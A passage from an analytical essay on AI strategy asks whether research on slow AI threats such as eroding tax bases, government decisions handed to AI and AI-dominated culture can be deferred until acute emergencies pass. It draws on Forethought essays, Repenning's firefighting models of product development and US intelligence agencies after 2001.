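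*Which questions can't we punt*, a Forethought essay, extends the case for waiting. It proposes that researchers concentrate on an early period ending a month or two after humanity's capacity for AI strategy research reaches 100 times today's level. Its guess is that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. It argues that questions that matter only after that period should mostly wait, with a low-effort first attempt now in case the added research capacity never comes.

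A commenter replied that this works only if researchers can be sure which topics will get the extra labour. If there is a 50% chance that a topic later receives more than 100 times as much work, and a 50% chance that it receives no appreciable extra, work on it today keeps about half its value. If the chance of abundant later work is 90%, today's work keeps about a tenth. With the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumes, people should then do 50% or 10% as much early work on the topic, respectively, as they otherwise would. Halving a project's value often will not change what a particular person should do, since one project can easily be more than twice as good as another.

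The commenter thought a probability above 90% was hard to justify. AI may improve faster at engineering than at philosophy, the company with the best AI may not use it for this work, or the answers may be needed sooner than anyone expected. Crowding out is a further reason for doubt, because even plentiful AI labour could go to emergencies.

The reply in defence of the essay was that after a technological explosion, some tasks will be so easy that somebody will almost certainly do them. People living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space before anyone reached the moon. This is a good answer to crowding out where the task is pure analysis, because even very busy people can spare a little attention for something that takes almost no effort. But a parliament still has to find time to debate the analysis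 and pass a law.

### When superintelligence cannot take over the problem

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a sceptic who thinks alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and no other problem will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the other problems. Either way, the sceptic sees no reason to work on those other problems now.

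MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with the sceptic about some problems. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, then searching for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. The example works because waiting does not make the search harder, and a chemist who starts in ten years can look for the same molecule with better tools.

Other problems arise before AI can deal with them. AI may disrupt public reasoning before anyone can use AI to govern that disruption competently. A coup carried out with moderately capable AI could also come before superintelligence, which would not help everyone else if the plotters controlled it. Sometimes people can delay the problem. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System until society has had time to consult superintelligence about how to govern space.

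The chance to prevent a problem can also disappear before the problem arrives, partly because early decisions set precedents. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how large their drone armies become. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Time lags are another reason. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Officials need time to learn enough to make good decisions. Political leaders and chief executives also serve for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken their posts long before.

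MacAskill and Moorhouse also point to the veil of ignorance, which means choosing rules before you know what position you will have under them. The United States and China could each promise that if it wins the race to superintelligence, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. But once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that promise. The same applies to limits on power within a country. Davidson expects people's incentives to act on gradual disempowerment to grow as it becomes visible, but in these cases the incentives of the most powerful people get worse over time.

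Finally, early work can affect how superintelligence helps. Collecting good data and building specialised tools could make AI useful for a problem a few months sooner, which might matter a lot during an intelligence explosion. Governments could remove rules that stop officials from using AI. Developers can decide whether an AI adviser flatters politicians and serves their narrow interests, or challenges their views and refuses some requests. Companies and governments can also influence whether the best advice is available to only a handful of leaders or to most of the public.

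They list nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences among the problems that can probably wait, because they expect both to come late. They still want a few people to develop expertise in these areas.

Each condition is persuasive on its own, but the conditions are easy to satisfy because almost every political problem involves some precedent or delay. The list is therefore more useful for identifying which part of a problem is urgent than for deciding how many people should work on it.

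MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly ask whether superintelligence could do the work, and do not estimate how a larger human field would divide its time. But their picture of the period suggests attention would be scarce. They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade, while people and institutions would speed up much less. They compare this to living through 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Politicians in that position would probably deal with the most urgent problems.

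### An inequality for safe waiting

For a slow threat, the question of timing comes down to two dates and two lengths of time. Let A be the date when the acute period ends and people become free. Let R be the time they then need to find a remedy, I the time it takes to put the remedy in place, and L the date of lock-in. Waiting is safe only if

A + R + I < L.

Better information and help from AI shorten R. Time lags keep I long even when R is close to zero, and missed precedents can make it longer still. L may come early if the remedy depends on an agreement that people will sign only while they don't know whom it will favor. Crowding out moves A later. A can be the date when enough people are free even though emergencies continue, but that date never comes if emergencies keep absorbing the whole field as it grows.

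Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, because the people who are free later must also want the remedy. The condition also does not cover harm before lock-in, which people could reverse but would still have to live through.

The dates in the following example are invented, and each means the start of the year unless marked otherwise. Lock-in comes in 2040, and any remedy takes five years to put in place.

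| Invented case | Work starts | Time to find a remedy | Remedy in place | Compared with lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, with little AI help | 2027 | 6 years | 2038 | 2 years early |
| Wait until the crises end | 2034 | 3 years | 2042 | 2 years late |
| Wait, with very strong AI help | 2034 | 6 months | Mid-2039 | 6 months early |
| Wait, with very strong AI help but longer crises | 2037 | 6 months | Mid-2042 | 2½ years late |

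With very strong AI help, the plan to wait works, but by only six months, and it fails if the crises last three more years. Even instant research would not help then, because 2037 plus five years is 2042.

Nobody knows these dates, so suppose instead that lock-in is equally likely to come at any moment between the start of 2035 and the start of 2055. A remedy in place at the start of 2038 then has a 3/20, or 15%, chance of being too late. If people wait and have it in place at the start of 2042, the chance is 7/20, or 35%. Waiting adds 20 percentage points of risk in this example, but it could still be worthwhile if the same people would reduce some acute risk by more than that in the meantime.

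In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives an 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI that runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks people working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

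Ord adds that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which is another reason to favour quick projects. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But this reason also depends on the later field having people to spare for slow threats. If those threats are just as neglected in ten years, a project that takes that long to produce results loses much less of its value, which strengthens the case for founding a field to work on them.

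Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, tentatively recommends that people working to improve a future without an AI takeover plan mainly for scenarios in which full automation of AI research is at least ten years away. It notes that researchers have analysed gradual disempowerment in depth only in the last few years, so another decade or two of study might reveal much better options. This is the same point Ord makes about nearsightedness, but the better options will appear only if someone works on the problem in the meantime.

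People could also try to delay lock-in. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* considers a plan to develop human-level AI, use it to work on the world's major problems, and perhaps pause before superintelligence. This would leave more time to find and adopt a remedy. But the plan does nothing about misuse or misalignment, and the human-level AI would already have to be safe against both. The acute period might therefore continue through the pause.

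### States that no longer depend on taxed labour

Of the slow threats that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the loss of the wage tax base looks like the one where most of the research can wait. Wages would have to shrink a great deal before states stopped relying on taxing them, and governments count their tax receipts every year, so the change would be hard to miss. Research done now would also suffer seriously from nearsightedness, because nobody yet knows who will earn most of the profits from AI, where they will be based or what kind of tax would reach them. AI economists could probably help a great deal with these questions.

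The political part is more urgent. A lasting remedy would have to give citizens leverage that does not depend on their work, perhaps through constitutional guarantees or ownership of AI companies. Such changes take years, and citizens are best placed to demand them while the state still needs their taxes and labour, so lock-in could come long before wages reach zero. Part of the veil of ignorance has already lifted, since the leading AI companies are already known.

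One compromise is to agree on a commitment now and leave the details for later. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose something similar for the intelligence explosion, with a trigger point that everyone accepts in advance, such as AI doing 50% of the work of machine learning researchers. A legislature could decide that some protection for citizens takes effect when taxes on wages fall below a certain share of revenue. Economists could work out the best tax on AI profits afterwards. A later government could repeal the law unless it was part of a constitution.

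### Government decisions delegated to AI

This threat cannot wait, because it does not require superintelligence. An agency can start accepting an AI system's recommendations as soon as they are good enough to save time. Its early contracts and rules about human approval will set precedents. Officials who stop making decisions may also lose the ability to check the ones AI makes, and an agency would need years to train replacements. A remedy would take longer to put in place because, as in Kulveit's objection to waiting, the institutions that have to act would already have changed.

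*Which questions can't we punt* likewise lists which checks and balances will fail in the AI era as a question people must answer in advance. If people first notice a failure when a court or an inspector can no longer restrain the government, nobody may be left with the power to repair the damage.

Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's recommendations could make the problem worse. In 2025 they wrote that British and American civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the best public AI models. They wanted governments to loosen the rules and train staff, so that officials would have good advice when it mattered. The same changes would make it easier for officials to hand decisions over to AI. Officials could perhaps get the advice without losing control if they had to give their own reasons for each decision and could still overrule the system, but somebody has to design such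 rules before agencies settle into other habits.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI system should do if it has been told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. The developer has to settle this before the government relies on the system. Rules for AI that far exceeds any official's abilities can probably wait, because today's researchers would have to guess what such systems could do.

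### Culture produced mainly by AI

Culture is the hardest of the three to judge because the remedy and the deadline are so unclear. MacAskill and Moorhouse list epistemic disruption among the challenges that could arrive before superintelligence can help. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think harmful ideas may face weaker limits than in the past, and they add that AI could search for the ideas that spread best.

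They still expect AI's effect on reasoning to be positive overall, partly because users should prefer honest models. They cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered specific beliefs that researchers had chosen to correct. It is weak evidence about a culture in which AI systems write most of what people read and nobody has chosen how beliefs will shift.

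A larger field would also be least likely to help with culture by default. Forethought expects institutions to respond best to problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. It ranks catastrophic risks highest on this measure and the corruption of human values lowest. If governments and funders follow that order, they will address culture last. Lock-in might also go unnoticed, because people whose values have changed may see nothing to fix.

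That makes waiting risky, but acting early has its own problems. A government that tried to protect culture from AI today would have to decide which ideas count as healthy, and that could do more damage than the AI. Most research on remedies should probably wait until the problem is clearer.

One commenter on the Forethought essay worried that people who deal constantly with a dominant AI system might adapt to it and permanently lose the morals particular to their culture. To detect this in 2040, researchers would need a record of what people in different countries believed, valued and wrote before AI produced most of what they read. That record has to be collected now, because nobody in 2040 can survey the people of 2026. A few social scientists and archivists could start the work, and hardly any of them would be useful in a cybersecurity emergency.

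## Firefighting in product development, and a model of a growing workforce

If people leave slow threats until the emergencies end, what an overstretched workforce does in the meantime matters a lot. Management researchers have studied a similar problem in companies that develop new products. They call the unplanned work of fixing problems shortly before a launch "firefighting". Many companies do it every year, although almost everyone agrees that it is wasteful.

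Nelson Repenning, a management researcher at MIT, tried to explain this with a computer model. In *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (2001), he concluded that firefighting can cause more firefighting, so a single year of overload can do permanent damage.

### A company with two products

The model simulates a company, using rules that Repenning based on studies of real manufacturers. The company launches one product a year and takes two years to develop each, so its engineers always have two products to work on. The product due later is in concept development, which includes work such as finding out what customers want. The product due sooner is in design and testing, where engineers also redo whatever fails.

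Concept work makes the later design work less prone to error. If the engineers finish all of it, 18.75% of design tasks go wrong the following year. If they skip it, 75% go wrong. In between, the error rate p depends on f, the fraction of concept work they completed the year before:

p = 0.1875 + 0.5625 × (1 − f).

If each attempt at a task fails with probability p, engineers carry out an average of 1/(1 − p) tasks for each one that ends up correct, because a redone task can fail again. Each product has 180 concept tasks and 1,500 design tasks. The design tasks and their rework total about 1,850 with good preparation and 6,000 with none, so skipping the 180 concept tasks in one year adds more than 4,000 tasks in the next.

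The engineers can do 3,600 tasks a year, which is plenty for a well-prepared product and far too few for a badly prepared one. (These totals ignore the time that testing takes, so the company has less slack than they suggest.)

When time is short, the engineers do new design tasks first, then rework, then concept development if any time is left. Repenning took this rule from practice. A project manager at one company said that "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch". The rule can be sensible for the product in question, since a defective product may injure customers and a nearly finished one will bring in money soonest. Managers also tend to keep spending on a project because they have already spent so much on it.

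### How one bad year becomes permanent

If this year's product has more problems than usual, engineers leave next year's concept work to fix them, so next year's product reaches the design stage badly prepared. More of its tasks then fail, and fixing them pulls even more engineers off the product after that. The loop can also help the company, because a well-prepared product needs little rework, which frees engineers to prepare the next one.

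Repenning tested the model by giving the company extra work for one year and then returning the workload to normal. The company gradually recovered from a 20% increase, but after a 25% increase it kept getting worse until the engineers did hardly any concept work.

The two outcomes lie on either side of a tipping point. In a simplified version of the model, a company that completes 60% of its concept work one year completes about 70% the next year and almost 95% the year after. If a company starts at 40%, the share it completes falls to about 25% and keeps falling.

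The exact threshold depends on the model's inputs. In *Why Firefighting Is Never Enough*, Laura Black and Repenning used a more detailed version based on one manufacturer, and their simulated company could absorb a temporary increase of up to about 40%.

The number of engineers determines whether the company has a tipping point. A company with enough engineers to handle even a completely unprepared product recovers from any shock, while one with too few to handle a well-prepared product slides into firefighting even without a shock. The tipping point exists between these extremes, and the closer the company is to full capacity, the smaller the shock needed to push it into firefighting.

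This offers some support for deferral, because a safety field that grew large enough could escape the trap if its workload stayed the same. But Repenning points out that a company that can cope without concept work has to employ so many engineers that it gives up the savings concept work was supposed to bring.

### Firefighting at real manufacturers

In *Past the Tipping Point* (2001), Repenning, Gonçalves and Black describe more than five years of research at large American manufacturers. They began with case studies of four companies in different industries, then followed one company through three annual launches. They interviewed every development team that finished a product and read the problem logs.

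One example is "Project X" at a maker of recreational products. The project started late, and its team rushed the early work. Prototypes revealed serious flaws a few months before the launch. Engineers worked almost non-stop, the vice-president of development joined in, and the product came out on time. The company was pleased with itself. But it had taken engineers from other projects without changing the schedules, so those projects also entered the design stage with poor concepts.

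Repenning and colleagues think managers have trouble learning from this. When a manager moves an engineer to a product in trouble, that product quickly improves, but the harm to other products appears years later. Managers are then likely to blame lazy or undisciplined staff. Companies also reward people for last-minute rescues. One senior manager said, "then we make a hero out of that person", whereas an engineer who prevents a crisis has no rescue to point to.

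The manufacturer that Black visited for three months in 1998 had added engineers and introduced stricter project reviews, but its staff were still working feverishly before each launch. Black and Repenning do not compare the growth in staff with the growth in workload, so the extra engineers may still have helped. The case is evidence only that an organisation can expand and still be firefighting.

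Growth can also add work at first. Repenning and colleagues warn overloaded companies against introducing new development tools, because learning to use them takes time and could push the company past its tipping point. New recruits probably have a similar effect on AI safety. They need supervision from experienced researchers, whom an organisation would also want in an emergency.

### Why deadlines win

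Organisations can neglect planning even without a crisis. In 1958 the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon observed that routine drives out planning, as Abramowitz summarises it on his blog. In a later passage, which appears in Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning*, Simon compares this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. He blames everyday activities as well as crises. An AI safety team that has to test every new model before release could therefore neglect slow threats even in a year with no incidents.

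Psychologists have looked for the same tendency in individuals. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments on how people choose between urgent and important tasks. In one, 124 people chose between two product-review tasks, one with a reward of three chocolates and the other with five. When the tasks were equally urgent, almost everyone chose five. The researchers told another group that the three-chocolate task had to be finished within 10 minutes and the other within 24 hours. According to ScienceAlert, 31% of this group chose the urgent task. In later experiments with money, many people also chose the urgent task, and those who felt busy were more likely to do so.

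The effect has limits. More than two-thirds of the people in the chocolate experiment still chose the better reward. In *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* (2018), Patrick Ercolano reports that the effect was weaker when the researchers reminded people of the rewards as they chose.

In her master's thesis, *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, Wu (2024) found a bias in the other direction. Participants played a game in which they chose the order of several tasks, each with a deadline and a point value. Those who planned the whole order in advance did nearly as well as possible, while those who did not plan ahead gave too much weight to the points and too little to the deadlines.

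The rewards in these experiments were also much clearer than they are in AI safety. Nobody can say how many points a year of research on gradual disempowerment is worth, so a funder choosing between that research and an emergency gets no reminder of the kind that weakened the effect. But an intruder in a power company's computers may in fact be more important than that research. The experiments support a worry that organisations will do too much urgent work, but they are little help in judging how much is too much.

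Ercolano also describes research by Zhu and other colleagues in which people judged a task to be harder when its deadline was further away, even if the deadline had nothing to do with the difficulty. This could lead them to put the task off or give up. The effect was smaller for well-defined tasks. Research on slow threats has distant deadlines. It also has few well-defined tasks, as Duvenaud admits of gradual disempowerment.

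### A growing field under two rules

The model in this part is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let N be the number of people in the safety field. Let A be acute demand, the number of people needed to deal with emergencies. Suppose the field follows Repenning's rule and gives emergencies strict priority. The number of people left for slow threats is then

S = N − A,

or zero if acute demand is larger than the field.

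| People in the field | Acute demand | Left for slow threats | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 0% |

The same tenfold growth can multiply the work on slow threats by 30 or end it, depending on how much acute demand grows. Slow threats are left with fewer than the original 200 only if acute demand exceeds 9,800, more than twelve times its starting level.

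A small difference in growth rates can take years to show. Suppose the field starts with 1,000 people and grows by 20% a year, while acute demand starts at 800 people and grows by 22%. The number of people free for slow threats rises from 200 to about 370 after eight years, then falls, reaching zero during the fourteenth year. Someone looking at the first eight years would see more people working on slow threats and might reasonably conclude that growth was solving the problem.

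A field could instead send each new person wherever they would do the most good. Assume, as Cotton-Barratt does, that the value of work rises with the logarithm of the number of people doing it. Give acute work a weight of w and slow work a weight of 1. The total value is then

w × ln(A) + ln(S), with A + S = N,

where A is now the number of people the field chooses to put on emergencies. One more person adds w/A to the value of acute work or 1/S to the value of slow work. If these differ, moving somebody to the more valuable work would help, so the best division makes them equal:

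S = N/(w + 1).

With emergencies weighted 4 to 1 over slow work, slow work gets 20% of the field, or 200 people out of 1,000. Suppose emergencies become much more serious while the field grows to 10,000, and the weights change to 19 to 1. Slow work's share then falls to 5%, as in the third row of the table, but the number of people doing it rises to 500. That number would fall below 200 only if the weights passed 49 to 1.

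Under this second rule, growth alone therefore never causes slow work to be neglected. As more people join the acute work, each one adds less to it, and at some point the next person would add more elsewhere. Acute work crowds out slow work only if emergencies get strict priority and are numerous enough to occupy all the newcomers, or if the importance of emergencies grows faster than the field.

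The logarithm builds part of this result into the model, because it makes the first person on slow threats almost infinitely valuable. A more cautious version replaces ln(S) with ln(1 + S/50), so that the first person is worth only 1/50. With weights of 19 to 1, a field of fewer than 950 people should then put nobody on slow threats. Growth still helps, though, because a field of 10,000 should put about 450 people on them.

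The real safety field probably falls between the two rules. Strict priority makes sense inside an AI company during a break-in, much as it does at a manufacturer before a launch. But the field also includes universities and institutes with their own budgets, which can take account of what everyone else is doing. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 people always work on emergencies and the other 2,000 can choose. If 500 of those 2,000 work on slow threats, the field reaches the same 19-to-1 division as it would if everyone could choose. Most organisations could therefore put emergencies first without much effect on the division, unless the same funders and senior people also made the decisions for the independent ones.

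### What could make acute demand level off

Under strict priority, work on slow threats would benefit most from a limit on acute demand. If acute crises never needed more than 4,000 people, everyone who joined the field after it reached that size would be free for other work.

Acute demand on safety researchers may have a limit, partly because people can reuse a good fix. Once a developer has found a safe way to isolate AI agents during testing, other developers can copy it. The work then depends on how many kinds of emergency there are, which may grow more slowly than the number of incidents. Security firms, police forces and public health agencies already deal with emergencies, and if they learned to handle routine AI incidents, acute demand on safety researchers could fall even while incidents became more common. AI tools might reduce the labour each incident needs, though they may speed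 up some kinds of research more than others. Governments or companies could also slow the release of dangerous systems, giving responders time to catch up.

These might not be enough, because attackers change their methods after each fix and more capable AI systems can fail in new ways. Companies are also giving AI agents more tasks, which creates more places where something can go wrong.

Better monitoring could also add to the load. Black and Repenning found a similar effect in their simulated company. In the original model, tests late in development uncovered many defects, and engineers stopped work on the next product to fix them. When Black and Repenning removed the late prototype tests and let engineers test parts only when they had nothing else to do, product quality dropped much further after an overload. But the company eventually recovered from every overload they tried, because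 with fewer known defects, engineers had time to prepare the next product.

They do not recommend this, since few companies could survive selling such bad products in the meantime. A safety field that stopped looking for AI incidents would take an even greater risk. But the result suggests that a field that improves its monitoring should expect acute demand to rise for a while, even if AI systems are no more dangerous than before.

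Black and Repenning also tested the less drastic option of ignoring minor problems. The company fixed only 20% of late defects, generously assuming that it could identify the important ones without any effort. This slightly improved its normal performance, but a large overload could still trap it in firefighting. Repenning and colleagues instead recommend keeping some staff unassigned as a buffer and cancelling weak projects early. AI safety organisations could copy the buffer by keeping some people on call for emergencies instead of taking researchers off slow threats. But they cannot cancel a crisis that someone else causes, such as a cyberattack, the way a company can cancel a weak project.

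### Whether racing could feed the emergencies

In the company Repenning describes, neglected work later becomes an emergency. Many slow threats do not obviously behave like this. For example, neglecting research on how states will raise money after wages decline does not make an AI system more likely to break into a bank.

Racing is a more plausible case. AI companies and countries race when each hurries for fear that a rival will get ahead. A racing company may cut a month from testing, and some of the flaws it misses may cause incidents after release. If safety researchers then work on the incidents, fewer of them work on the agreements and inspections that would let rivals slow down together. The race continues, and the next system also comes out with too little testing. This is the same loop as in product development, with work on racing in place of concept work. Repenning didn't test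 whether it happens in AI, so for now the argument relies on the mechanism described here.

The workforce model can include this loop. Suppose a field of 1,000 people staffs emergencies first, and everyone left over works on racing. Emergencies each year require 1,100 people, minus 1.5 for each person who worked on racing the year before. If 200 people work on racing one year, emergencies require 800 the next, which leaves 200 for racing again, so the split stays the same.

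Suppose that an unusual incident takes 20 of these people away for one year. With only 180 on racing, acute demand rises to 830 the next year and leaves 170. The number working on racing then falls to 155, about 133, 99 and 48, and by the sixth year it reaches zero and stays there.

Growth can break this loop. A field of 1,200 could cover the worst case of 1,100 and have 100 people left for racing. Their work would reduce acute demand to 950 the next year, leaving 250 people for racing, and the situation would keep improving. But if the worst case grew as fast as the field, to 1,320, the larger field would also be stuck, with no one left for racing.

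The result also depends on the invented figure of 1.5. Suppose each person working on racing saves only half a person's emergency work, and acute demand is still 800 when 200 people work on racing. If racing work loses 20 people, the shortfall shrinks to 10 the next year and 5 the year after, so the field recovers by itself. The trap appears only if early work saves more labour than it takes. Concept development easily meets that condition in Repenning's model, but nobody has measured whether work on racing does.

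If work on racing meets that condition, even someone who cares only about emergencies has a reason to protect it during a crisis. The same argument may apply to work on some of the disruptions in Kasirzadeh's scenario, such as the loss of public trust, because they make a later cyberattack harder to contain. It gives much less reason to protect research on wages, taxes and political leverage. That research could prevent a great deal of harm without reducing the number of break-ins, so a field that puts emergencies first would still give it only the people left over.

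## American intelligence and emergency agencies after September 2001

After al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, American intelligence agencies hired thousands of analysts, and the federal government gave states and cities billions of dollars to prepare for another attack. Both fields also had less urgent work. Intelligence analysts study how the world changes over years and decades, and emergency services prepare for floods and hurricanes.

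The intelligence agencies are a closer match than the emergency agencies for the question of slow AI threats. Hurricanes and bombings are both sudden, so if terrorism drew the emergency agencies' attention away from hurricanes, one acute threat displaced another.

### Thousands of new analysts

The government kept its total intelligence budget secret in those years, but some staff figures are public. In a 2006 progress report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which had opened the year before to coordinate the agencies, said it had catalogued 17,000 analysts. Heidenrich (2007) wrote in *The State of Strategic Intelligence*, an article in a CIA journal, that about half of all analysts had less than five years' experience. If both figures are right, roughly 8,500 analysts had joined since about the time of the attacks. Some replaced people who had left, so the workforce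 grew by less than that.

The new analysts had few experienced colleagues to learn from. Michael Hayden, the CIA's incoming director, told Congress in 2006 that for every ten CIA analysts with less than four years' experience, only one had more than ten years'. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, had warned in 2004 that the government was using up its small pool of counterterrorism analysts and linguists. It said that expanding the pool would take time as well as money.

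### How daily reports displaced research

The most detailed official account of crowding out comes from the WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed after American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, led the commission. Its 2005 *Overview* described agencies overwhelmed by demands for current intelligence, or reports on the day's events for officials who have to act on them.

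The WMD Commission's *Analysis* chapter reports that managers and analysts throughout the agencies said they could not find time for long-term research. Agencies often rewarded analysts for the number of pieces they wrote, and offices competed for space in the President's Daily Brief, a secret summary for the president. Studies of weapons proliferation lost out partly because they were too cumbersome for a short briefing and briefers without technical training had trouble discussing them.

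One analyst who worked on Iraq spent so much time on current intelligence that he gave up long-term research, and then stopped reading the daily incoming reports. A junior colleague with no expertise on Iraqi weapons picked out reports that might interest him. The commission called this an unusually dramatic case. His situation resembles the firefighting in product development, because he was neglecting the reading he needed to get his own urgent reports right.

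But long-term work was already declining before 2001. Heidenrich cites a survey of several hundred analysts from around 2005, in which one recalled that they could spend 60% of their time on long-term products about 15 years earlier, compared with 20% to 25% at the time of the survey. He dates the decline to the end of the Cold War. In the early 1990s, a reform brought analysts closer to the officials they served, who mostly wanted quick answers to specific questions. Heidenrich thinks the war on terrorism intensified this change. The attacks therefore explain only part of the neglect, some of which would probably have continued without an acute crisis.

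If every analyst's time had shifted as much as this one's, the workforce would have had to grow to between 2.4 and 3 times its old size to keep the total hours of long-term work constant. One person's memory is weak evidence for the size of the shift, and Heidenrich admits that some supervisors thought the agencies were doing more strategic work than people realised. Still, even after the growth, the agencies clearly had few analysts to spare. The WMD Commission wanted perhaps 50 analysts, about 0.3% of the 17,000, to specialise in public sources such as newspapers and academic research, and conceded that taking even these from other work would be a real loss.

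Long-term analysis also includes more than work on slow threats. A two-year study of Iraq's weapons programmes, for example, would be long-term research on an acute threat. Heidenrich objects to equating strategic intelligence with long-range forecasts because he thinks strategic intelligence should support a strategy over whatever period the strategy covers. The complaints are therefore better evidence that urgent work displaced careful work than that it displaced work on slow threats.

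### A unit shielded from daily demands

The WMD Commission proposed a separate unit where analysts could do long-term research without having to produce daily reports. It would belong to the National Intelligence Council, a small group of senior analysts who write assessments on behalf of all the agencies. At least half the unit's staff would come from other offices on temporary assignments, typically of two years. Because they would come straight from daily work, they would know which questions mattered to officials and be less likely to pursue topics that interested only themselves. They would then take their deeper knowledge back to their old offices.

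The commission also wanted at least one research institute outside the government. The agencies would fund it but leave it largely independent, and it could pay top experts more than the agencies normally did.

The White House (2005) replied that the unit's aim was sound but promised only to explore ways of achieving it. It rejected the institute, saying that existing arrangements with outside researchers were enough.

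The council got its Long Range Analysis Unit in 2005, according to *Mathew Burrows*, the World Economic Forum's short biography of the official who set it up. By the time of ODNI's progress report, the unit had finished assessing democratisation around the world and strategies for promoting it, and had begun several other projects.

This protection was incomplete. Heidenrich reports that Robert Hutchings, a former chairman of the council, worried that its staff were spending too much time helping with the president's morning briefings. In the letter accompanying its report, the WMD Commission had similarly advised the Director of National Intelligence not to prepare or attend every presidential briefing, because a director absorbed in current intelligence would neglect the agencies' long-term needs. Heidenrich also doubted that the unit would change the agencies much, because the council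 had only 18 members to train thousands of analysts, and those doing long forecasts worked apart from everyone else.

Even so, the unit and its successor lasted about twenty years. The unit became the Strategic Futures Group, according to *Casimir Yost*, the Institute for the Study of Diplomacy's biography of Yost, who directed both. He moved from one to the other in 2011, according to the Ditchley Foundation. The group produced Global Trends, a public report every four years on the forces shaping the world, and the sixth edition came out in 2017, as World Politics Review's *The National Intelligence Council Paints a Grim Future of ‘Disruption’* (2017) noted. ODNI added an Office of Net Assessment in 2019. Its director told Breaking Defense (2019) that it would study how technology and the world were changing and recommend how the intelligence agencies should respond.

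A small amount of long-term analysis therefore survived years of war and counterterrorism, but its influence is less certain. Intelligence planners used the 2008 edition of Global Trends to write scenarios for their own agencies' future. However, *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* concludes that the Global Trends reports had little direct impact on policy and that agencies' day-to-day operations often displaced planning.

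Tulsi Gabbard, then ODNI's director, abolished the Strategic Futures Group for a different reason, as part of a reorganisation announced on 20 August 2025 (ODNI, 2025). Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the reorganisation would cut the office's staff from nearly 2,000 that February to about 1,300. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accuses the group of neglecting its original purpose and pushing a partisan agenda, and claims that a draft of the next Global Trends violated professional standards. Former officials suggested another motive, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, saying that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

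In both accounts, the group did not lose its staff to an emergency. But one decision in the same reorganisation looks more like crowding out. Gabbard directed the agencies' advanced research organisation to invest in solutions to near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might never become relevant.

### Terrorism grants and Hurricane Katrina

The growth in emergency funding is easier to measure. The Office for Domestic Preparedness helped states and cities train and equip police officers, firefighters, medical crews and other first responders. Its grants rose from about $91 million in the 2001 fiscal year to about $2.7 billion in 2003, according to *Homeland Security* (2005) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office had existed since 1998 to prepare for terrorist incidents, so the added money went toward preparing for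 terrorism.

Much of the money went out before anyone had a national assessment of what responders lacked. GAO noted that in early 2005 the office was still drafting the standards it would use to find the gaps.

In a second report that July, GAO put total grants to state and local governments at $11.3 billion over four years. It found that most of the 2005 grant funding for first responders went to three programmes that focused on terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security gave terrorism special emphasis because laws and presidential directives required it to.

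President Bush had also told the department in 2003 to help responders prepare for all hazards, including natural disasters. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reports that the department agreed to shift its focus only in 2005, after responders complained. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast that August, probably too soon for the change to have had much effect.

Much of what went wrong had causes other than the department's priorities, though the timing makes it easy to blame them for the poor response. The levees around New Orleans gave way, and the mayor's order for everyone to leave came less than a day before landfall. Congressional investigators later found failures at every level of government. Some of these, such as poor leadership, could have done as much harm even if the city had spent all its grants on preparing for hurricanes.

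GAO's figures also don't show that funding for natural disasters fell. Hurricane budgets could have stayed the same and still become a smaller share of the total as terrorism grants grew thirtyfold. Even so, hurricanes may have received less attention from state officials, who from 2003 had to apply for the new grants within 30 days of each announcement.

Some of the preparation for terrorism could also help in a hurricane. The department had listed 36 capabilities that first responders needed, and GAO found that 30 of them were similar for terrorist attacks and for natural or accidental disasters. The overlap was greatest in response and recovery. A medical team that has practised treating hundreds of bomb victims, for example, should be more useful after a flood. Prevention overlapped least, because a hurricane involves no plot to disrupt. But GAO was comparing what responders needed, which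 is little evidence of how well the money they received prepared them for Katrina.

### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

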